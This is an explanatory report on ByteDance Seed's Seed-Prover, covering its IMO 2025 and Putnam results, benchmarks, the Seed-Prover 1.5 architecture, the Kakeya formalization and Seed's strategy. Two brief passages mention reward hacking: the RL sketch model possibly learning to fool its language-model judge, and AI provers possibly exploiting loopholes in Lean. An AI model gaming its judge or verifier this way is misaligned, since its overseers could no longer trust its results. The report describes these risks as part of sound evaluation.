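| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 2024 | 28 (silver) | Translated by experts | 2 to 3 days |
| Seed-Prover and Seed-Geometry | 2025 | 30 (silver) | Translated by experts | Up to 3 days |
| Gemini Deep Think (Google) | 2025 | 35 (gold) | Ordinary language | 4.5 hours per paper |
| OpenAI's experimental model | 2025 | 35 (gold) | Ordinary language | 4.5 hours per paper |

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, the closest precedent for Seed-Prover, also learned by RL, with Lean checking its proofs. *AlphaProof and the IMO* compares the method to a game in which each new line of Lean is a move and the system wins if the checker accepts the finished proof. AlphaProof trained on 80 million statements that a program had translated into Lean, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

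Seed-Prover's two extra points don't show that it was stronger than AlphaProof. Epoch AI points out that AlphaProof solved a problem that Chen rated 40. The hardest problem Seed-Prover solved in 2025 was rated 25. Medals aren't a better way to compare years, because the cutoffs change. The gold cutoff in 2024 was 29, according to the IMO's *Results*, so Seed-Prover's 30 points would have won gold that year.

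Google had moved from Lean to ordinary language within a year. In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Luong and Lockhart (2025) present this as an advance because the new model needed no experts to translate problems and finished within the contestants' time limit. The model explored several lines of reasoning in parallel, and Google also gave it good solutions to other problems and general tips on IMO questions.

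OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, in a statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025), wrote that the IMO had invited OpenAI to take part in a Lean version about two months before the contest. OpenAI declined because it was working on general reasoning without the constraints of Lean. Its new training techniques were meant for tasks that are hard to verify, and a method that can handle those could be useful far beyond mathematics, while Lean can help only where someone can state the task formally.

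Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, argues in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* (2025) that readers don't have to trust the model or study its argument if Lean has checked the proof. She warns that language models can write arguments that sound logical but are wrong, and that in research mathematics the errors can be subtle. *Seed-Prover* adds that Lean is much cheaper than human graders and more reliable than a language model acting as judge.

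The 2025 results suggest that a model can write reliable proofs without Lean. Epoch AI notes that Google's and OpenAI's models had only one submission per problem, yet their five solutions contained no logical gaps. Publicly available models could also do well with repeated checking. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6% when it chose the best of 32 solutions, but solved five of the six problems when prompted to verify and revise its work. This process is much like Seed-Prover's light setting, except that it doesn't use Lean.

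Lean itself did not limit a system to silver either. The start-up Harmonic announced Lean proofs of the same five problems on 28 July. Its prover also worked from formal statements that included the answers, which a separate system had proposed.

### How mathematicians and Lean users judged the result

Most criticism concerned how companies ran and reported their tests. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, the mathematician Terence Tao listed changes that would make the IMO far easier for human teams, such as giving students several days per problem, putting the questions in a more convenient form, or letting students use proof assistants or share partial progress. All four describe Seed-Prover's run fairly well, though Tao was not writing about any one system. Seed-Prover's sharing of lemmas between attempts, for example, resembles teamwork. Google's parallel reasoning and tips also have counterparts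 on Tao's list.

Mowshowitz accepts these objections but thinks they matter mainly for comparing models with one another. He argues that most students would still score zero with several days and a team, so the results show real mathematical ability. Seed-Prover's proofs seem to show it too, although the extra time and the translation make it unfair to rank the model among the human silver medalists.

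The word "certified" can also mislead. A volunteer who helped grade the contest wrote in *IMO 2025* (2025) that claims of official grading were "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a few graders is not the same as going through the IMO's full official process. Google and Seed say that the IMO confirmed their scores, whereas OpenAI had three former medalists grade its proofs. But the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that the IMO could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computation they used or whether people had helped.

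For Problems 3, 4 and 5, the doubts about grading matter less, because Seed published its Lean proofs and anyone can run them through the checker. The remaining question about correctness is whether the formal statements match the original problems. Joseph Myers, a Lean contributor, had written a public set of statements and argued that AI developers should agree on a common version. Results are hard to compare when companies use their own statements, since one translation may be easier to prove than another.

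In Meiburg's discussion thread *Harmonic* (2025), Myers recalls raising this with both ByteDance and Harmonic and asking them to publish their versions of the unsolved Problem 6. Harmonic's chief executive replied that there were no official Lean statements because there had been no official AI contest. According to Myers, the IMO had apparently been ready to provide such statements, but the companies wanted the problems only in English.

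In the same thread, Myers argued that proofs from geometry engines don't count as formally verified, because these systems take some information from diagrams, such as how the points are arranged. By that standard, Seed had formally verified solutions to three problems by the deadline, though it earned full marks on four.

Other Lean users were struck by the length of the machine-written proofs. Harmonic's proof of Problem 1 was 96,000 characters long, twice the length of the longest human-written IMO solution that one user found in Lean's archive. Seed's proofs were also long. Myers pointed out that people shorten their proofs before adding them to the archive and move generally useful lemmas into Mathlib, while an AI system has to prove any missing facts inside its own solution. The machine-written proofs are therefore longer partly because they haven't been tidied up, but their length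 still makes them harder for people to learn from.

Observers also questioned how much the 2025 problems could show about AI systems. Evan Chen (2025), in *IMO 2024 and 2025*, was impressed by the progress of language models but called medal comparisons with people "more distracting than helpful". Chen, who helped grade Problem 3, solved it in about an hour and thought it much too easy for its place. Forty-five contestants tied on 35 points. Epoch AI concluded that the first five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far beyond any system of the time. The contest therefore showed little about performance on problems between those two levels, where Seed-Prover's limits probably lay.

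### Benchmark results and the weakness in combinatorics

Larger collections of problems give a better picture of what Seed-Prover could do in July 2025:

| Test | Seed-Prover | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| Past IMO problems | 121 of 155 | None listed |
| MiniF2F (mostly school contests) | 99.6% | 92.2% |
| PutnamBench (undergraduate contest) | 331 of 657 | 86 of 657 |
| CombiBench (combinatorics) | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
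| MiniCTX-v2 (real Lean projects) | 81.8% | 44.3% |

These gains come from longer searches as well as a better model. On PutnamBench, Seed-Prover solved 201 problems in the light setting, more than twice the earlier record, and 331 in the medium setting. The comparison on MiniCTX-v2 is also uneven, because the earlier score came from OpenAI's o4-mini, a general model that had eight attempts at each problem.

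The past IMO problems have public solutions, some of which may have been in the training data. The MiniCTX-v2 problems are less likely to have been, since they date from after November 2024. They come from areas such as mathematical analysis, high-energy physics and research-level number theory, so the high score suggests that Seed-Prover could solve more than contest problems.

Combinatorics was Seed-Prover's weakest subject. Among the past IMO problems, it proved 72 of 85 in algebra and 42 of 55 in number theory, but only 7 of 14 in combinatorics. On CombiBench it failed on 70 of the 100 problems, many of which introduce new concepts that the model has to work with from their definitions alone. The two IMO 2025 problems it failed to prove in time were also combinatorial.

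Problem 1, about lines that together cover a triangular grid of points, illustrates the difficulty. A person can see that, in any grid above a certain size, one line must run along a side of the triangle. Removing that line leaves a smaller version of the same problem, and repeating the step leaves only a small case to check. Epoch AI found that Google's and OpenAI's models used paragraphs of algebra instead of this one-sentence reduction, and suggested that language models lack the spatial intuition that makes the reduction obvious to people.

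## What has Seed's mathematics achieved since, and how far is it from the leading laboratories?

In December 2025, five months after the IMO, Seed released Seed-Prover 1.5, which proves far more theorems than the original with less computation. In 2026 Seed's general-purpose model scored at gold level on IMO problems, and Seed-Prover wrote most of a huge Lean proof of a recent geometry theorem. But other laboratories' models settled well-known open problems that year.

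### How Seed-Prover 1.5 builds a proof

*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes a system of three models. One writes a proof in ordinary language, a "sketch model" turns it into an outline in Lean, and an agent proves the lemmas in the outline. An agent is a model that decides which tools to use and when.

The original Seed-Prover revised whole proofs, while the new agent sends Lean one lemma at a time. Once Lean accepts a lemma, the agent can use it without writing it out again, which leaves more room for new reasoning. The agent can also search Mathlib for theorems by meaning and run Python programs, for example to test a guess on small numbers. An attempt ends after 28 tool calls or 64,000 tokens, but the agent can then start a new one from a summary of its progress.

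The sketch model's output looks like this simple example, which shows that $n^3 - n$ is always divisible by 6:

```lean
lemma two_dvd (n : ℤ) : 2 ∣ n^3 - n := by sorry
lemma three_dvd (n : ℤ) : 3 ∣ n^3 - n := by sorry
lemma six_of (m : ℤ) (h2 : 2 ∣ m) (h3 : 3 ∣ m) : 6 ∣ m := by sorry
theorem six_dvd (n : ℤ) : 6 ∣ n^3 - n :=
  six_of (n^3 - n) (two_dvd n) (three_dvd n)
```

The symbol `∣` means "divides", and `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The last line derives the theorem from the three lemmas, and Lean can check that derivation before the agent has proved any of the lemmas.

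Seed trained the sketch model with RL. A sketch received a reward of +1 if it had at least three lemmas, Lean accepted its structure, and a language model rated its quality at 0.7 or higher. Otherwise it received -1. The rating covered whether the lemmas followed the ordinary-language proof and were easier than the theorem, and a single false lemma led to rejection. The policy may learn to fool the language model, but a bad sketch would only waste search time. It can't produce a false proof, because Lean still checks every lemma.

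For each lemma, the agent makes three attempts, of up to three rounds each, to prove or disprove it. If it disproves the lemma, the sketch model revises the outline. If it does neither, the system treats the lemma as a new theorem, writes a proof in ordinary language and splits the theorem into further lemmas. A failure on `three_dvd`, for instance, might lead to separate lemmas for numbers that leave remainders of 0, 1 and 2 when divided by 3. On PutnamBench, the splitting could go four levels deep. If that wasn't enough, the system started again with the lemmas it had proved and could go four levels further.

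### What training changed, and what proofs cost

Seed trained the agent with a method based on VAPO, using a reward of +1 for a proof that Lean accepted and -1 for anything else. The problems included some that Seed had formalized from graduate textbooks. Seed removed problems that the starting model proved more than three times in a trial run and those it could not prove with any type of prompt.

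Over more than 1,000 training steps, success on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. The average attempt shrank from 28,000 tokens to 17,000, and its tool calls fell from about 15 to 10. Memorization could explain part of the rise in success, but accuracy also improved on 200 PutnamBench problems that Seed used to monitor progress. Seed chose the best-performing version of the agent before testing it on the full benchmark, which may slightly inflate its score. Long attempts remained a weakness. The average reward for those between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens was still negative at some points, meaning that more than half failed.

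The next table compares computing power used and results. An H20-day is one Nvidia H20 chip running for a day, and a TPU is Google's own AI chip. FATE-H has 100 problems at the level of honors and graduate courses, and FATE-X has 100 at the level of PhD qualifying exams or beyond.

| System | Computation per problem | PutnamBench | FATE-H | FATE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-Prover 1.0 (medium) | 18 H20-days | 50.4% | 35% | 9% |
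| Seed-Prover 1.5, agent alone | About 0.4 GPU-days | 54.4% | 57% | 10% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, full system | 10 H20-days | 87.9% | 80% | 33% |
| AlphaProof | 500 TPU-days | 56.1% | Not given | Not given |
| Aleph Prover | 1,834 tool calls | 75.8% | Not given | Not given |

If the H20 figures are averages over all problems, version 1.0 used about 36 H20-days for each PutnamBench problem it solved, and version 1.5 used about 11. The agent alone solved slightly more problems than version 1.0 with a small fraction of the computation, so most of the reduction came from the agent. The ordinary-language proofs, sketches and repeated splitting added 221 solved problems, for about 25 times the agent's computation. The comparison with AlphaProof is rougher because the chips differ.

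The number of problems solved grew with the logarithm of computation, so each doubling added about the same number. The system solved most problems in the first few hours and the last ones only after about two days. Combinatorics remained difficult. Version 1.5 solved 48% of CombiBench, although Seed found significant faults in the benchmark's formal statements.

### The 2025 contests, and the question of leakage

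Seed-Prover 1.5 proved the first five IMO 2025 problems within 16.5 hours, using up to about 20 H20-days on each. Problem 1 took the longest, while Problem 3 took five hours, Problem 4 took eight and Problem 5 took one. The original Seed-Prover had taken three days each on Problems 3 and 4. Part of the speedup came from running more of the search in parallel.

ByteDance Seed's *Seed Prover 1.5* (2025) describes the five solutions, worth 35 points, as reaching the gold cutoff "under previous IMO scoring standards". Seed ran the test itself five months after the contest, so the result isn't a medal.

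*Seed-Prover 1.5* says that the two 2025 contests it used as tests had "no chances of data leakage". The paper doesn't give enough support for this claim about the IMO, because solutions, including Seed's own Lean proofs, had been public since July and the paper gives no cutoff date for its training data. But the original Seed-Prover had proved the same five problems within a few days after the contest, so leakage isn't needed to explain how many problems version 1.5 solved, though it is a more serious concern for how quickly it solved them.

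The December 2025 Putnam competition is a cleaner test because it was held less than three weeks before Seed's announcement. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems within nine hours, using at most 40 H20-days of compute per problem. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two rivals, AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent, solved all 12. Axiom's prover also leads Lean's AI formalization leaderboard, having solved 264 problems. Seed was therefore close to the front in formal contest mathematics at the end of 2025, but not clearly ahead.

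### The limits Seed acknowledged

Seed also tried its prover on the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed hundreds of them. A public website tracks which remain open. Seed listed 15 that it had solved but described its successes as relatively simple mathematics. The list leaves out problems that a faulty formalization had made trivial.

Seed's list includes Erdős Problem 728, about divisibility of factorials. In January 2026, weeks after the list appeared, GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's prover Aristotle solved that problem. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls it the first Erdős problem that AI solved autonomously with no earlier solution in the literature. However, *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) explains that the original wording is ambiguous and that the January proof settled a strengthened version. Seed doesn't specify which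 version it proved, so it may have solved an easier one.

Seed attributed the gap between its systems and research mathematics to a "dependency issue". Unlike a self-contained contest problem, a research result usually builds on many earlier papers. A system would have to find the right papers, reason from them, and formalize the papers and the new results. Seed's main mathematical project of 2026 dealt with formalization.

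### The Kakeya formalization

A Kakeya set contains a line segment of length one in every direction. Such a set can have zero area in the plane, as Quanta Magazine's *New Proof Threads the Needle on a Sticky Geometry Problem* (2023) explains, and in higher dimensions its volume can be as small as one likes. According to the Kakeya conjecture, its dimension, which measures how thoroughly it fills space at ever finer scales, must still equal that of the space around it. Wang and Zahl (2022), in *Sticky Kakeya sets and the sticky Kakeya conjecture*, proved this in three dimensions for "sticky" sets, which look roughly alike at many scales. By 2025 they had proved the full three-dimensional conjecture, relying on the sticky case.

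In September 2026, Seed and a team led by Guo Shaoming at Nankai University published a Lean proof of the sticky Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions. The proof has about 1.8 million lines, according to China Science Daily's *校企联合完成三维粘性挂谷猜想形式化验证* (2026). Seed-Prover wrote about 90% of them, running many agents in parallel on Seed-Evolving, one of Seed's general models. Guo and three members of the team did the mathematical work and wrote some of the code. China News Service reported that Nankai and ByteDance have also set up a joint laboratory for mathematics and AI.

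The machine translated Wang and Zahl's proof into Lean on a very large scale, with people guiding the work. The length of the formalization is a poor measure of its difficulty. By ByteDance Seed's rule of thumb, a line of ordinary mathematics becomes 4 to 10 lines of Lean. Wang and Zahl's 2022 paper has 69 pages, or perhaps 3,000 lines, which would give at most about 30,000 lines of Lean. The formalization also draws on a second paper, but even twice that figure is a thirtieth of the actual length. The rest may be background theory that Mathlib lacks, or wordy machine-written code.

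Other formalizations of research papers have been much smaller. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that formalized seven theorems from two papers on Erdős problems, in three runs of roughly 4,000 to 15,000 lines each. In the Kakeya project, Seed's agents kept a far larger proof consistent, with mathematicians directing the work.

### Seed's general models and IMO 2026

Seed also improved at mathematics in ordinary language. In February 2026 it released Seed2.0, a family of general-purpose models. The largest, Seed2.0 Pro, scored 35 of 42 on IMO problems, missing only Problem 6, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance's Seed2.0 adds even more price pressure on Western AI models*. Google and OpenAI had earned the same score seven months earlier, under contest conditions. If Seed used the 2025 problems, as the missed Problem 6 suggests, solutions to those problems were already public.

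ByteDance Seed's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* (2026) also reports gold-level results on the Chinese Mathematical Olympiad. It says the model can "explore Erdős-level math problems", which is a weaker claim than saying it can solve them, and that the best models elsewhere were still ahead on some difficult benchmarks. Seed2.1 followed in June. Yang (2026), in *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布*, says its main advances are in agents, coding, and image and video handling.

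A score of 35 on the 2025 problems soon became less remarkable. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) presents SU-01, a model that scored 21 when it wrote its solutions directly and 35 with more test-time compute (computation spent while working on a problem).

The Chinese social media company RedNote announced that its model dots-note-3.0 scored a perfect 42 at the 2026 IMO, held in Shanghai in July. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, describes this as a first for AI. Huawei also announced a perfect score. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026), companies received the problems only after the contestants had finished, and RedNote says that it allowed no human intervention and that the organizers graded its solutions. Only seven of the 666 human contestants scored 42. An investor,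 Deedy Das, gave the problems to four models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported 42 points for each, but these solutions were not officially graded.

InternetUA's report mentions no entry from Seed, but it appeared when only Huawei and RedNote had announced results. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an open system from Nvidia that scored 30, enough for gold that year. The system wrote, checked and revised its proofs in ordinary language, without a formal prover.

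### Rivals and open problems

The larger gap is in new mathematics. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, an August 2026 survey, lists 50 open problems that researchers had fully resolved with substantial help from AI. They include Erdős's unit-distance problem, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane, and the sum-product conjecture of Erdős and Endre Szemerédi.

*AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* covers two results on the equations of fluid flow. One, formalized in Lean, shows that solutions of the Euler equations, which ignore viscosity, can break down in finite time. The other shows the same for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include viscosity, when an outside force acts on the fluid. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean.

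These headline successes don't show how often AI fails on open problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a formal search that tried all 353 Erdős problems then in a public Lean collection and resolved nine, or 2.5%. In another project, a model screened 700 conjectures in ordinary language, and human experts then evaluated the results. It reported 13 successes, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because some of the 13 were existing solutions that the search had found in the literature. The two projects therefore can't show whether formal or ordinary-language search works better.

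Seed's Kakeya project verified a theorem that people had already proved. Judging by published results, Seed is much closer to the leading laboratories in contests and formalization than in finding new proofs.

### Does formal proving keep an advantage?

Seed has questioned its own use of Lean. *Seed-Prover 1.5* notes that DeepSeekMath-V2, which writes proofs in ordinary language, came close to a perfect score on the 2024 Putnam, while AlphaProof, which uses Lean, did far worse on PutnamBench, which is easier on average. Seed answered that Lean gives large-scale RL an exact reward. Since then, ordinary-language systems have earned perfect IMO scores, so Lean is no longer necessary for top contest results.

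For research, the difficulty is checking the proofs. Errors in hard proofs often look plausible, and a model that reads a proof several times may notice a flaw only once. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a checker that reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if every reading finds it correct. The best version of this checker scored 82.1 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both accepting bad proofs and rejecting good ones. It beat GPT-5.5 but is still far less reliable than Lean.

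About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with Lean code. OpenAI has retracted three of the others because of a sign error, which is the kind of mistake Lean catches.

A Lean proof still needs scrutiny. Xena points out that Lean has had a bug that affected its soundness, meaning its guarantee against accepting false proofs. It adds that an AI may exploit loopholes. The post recommends tests for AI-written code and notes that nobody had yet applied them systematically to OpenAI's papers. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-written formalizations, warns that people must still check that the formal statements match the original ones.

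Formal proof also takes more computing time. *h1* (2026) reports on a prover whose 16 attempts at Erdős Problem 125 all ended because Lean ran out of time.

The two approaches are merging. For Problem 728, GPT-5.2 Pro wrote an argument in ordinary language and Aristotle turned it into a Lean proof. One of the theorems in *LeanMarathon* came from Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent, and was formalized later. Seed-Prover 1.5 does both steps in one system. Formal proving will probably remain useful for training and for proofs too long for people to check. But it may not remain a specialty, because general models increasingly do the proving. Seed-Prover ran on one for the Kakeya project, and AlphaProof Nexus, another formal prover, uses Gemini 3.1 Pro.

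### Seed's view of the gap, and its policy on distillation

On 3 December 2026, Zhu Wenjia, who led Seed before Wu Yonghui arrived, became the first member of its management to explain its strategy publicly in detail. Deng and Zhang (2026) report in *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* that Zhu acknowledged a fairly clear gap between Seed and frontier laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Zhu was speaking about AI models in general, not mathematics.

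Zhu pointed to data and computation as important differences. Citing industry estimates, Zhu said the leading laboratories pretrain on several times as much data as Chinese companies, perhaps close to 200 trillion tokens. At least half of that data may be synthetic, or written by models, which takes a great deal of computation. Seed plans to make its next model significantly larger. TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) mentions reports of a model with more than 5 trillion parameters, but ByteDance had not announced one.

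Zhu also explained why Seed doesn't use distillation, in this case training a model on the outputs of rivals' models. It would be the easiest way to release a strong model within months, and Seed had considered it. Zhu gave three reasons for the decision:

- Distillation will become less useful, because future models may do more of their reasoning internally, where others can't read it.
- It hides problems. After a team adds a large amount of distilled data late in training, it can no longer tell how good its earlier pretraining was.
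- It teaches the team little. A few trillion tokens of such data can quickly improve a model, but the team doesn't learn how to construct that data.

These reasons concern Seed's long-term ability to do research, but the policy puts it at a disadvantage in the short term. In August 2026, DoNews' *字节Seed* carried a report that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, opposed distillation even though the company's models had fallen behind those of its peers. Zhu accepted that if Seed's own research fails to catch up, the consequences for ByteDance could be severe.
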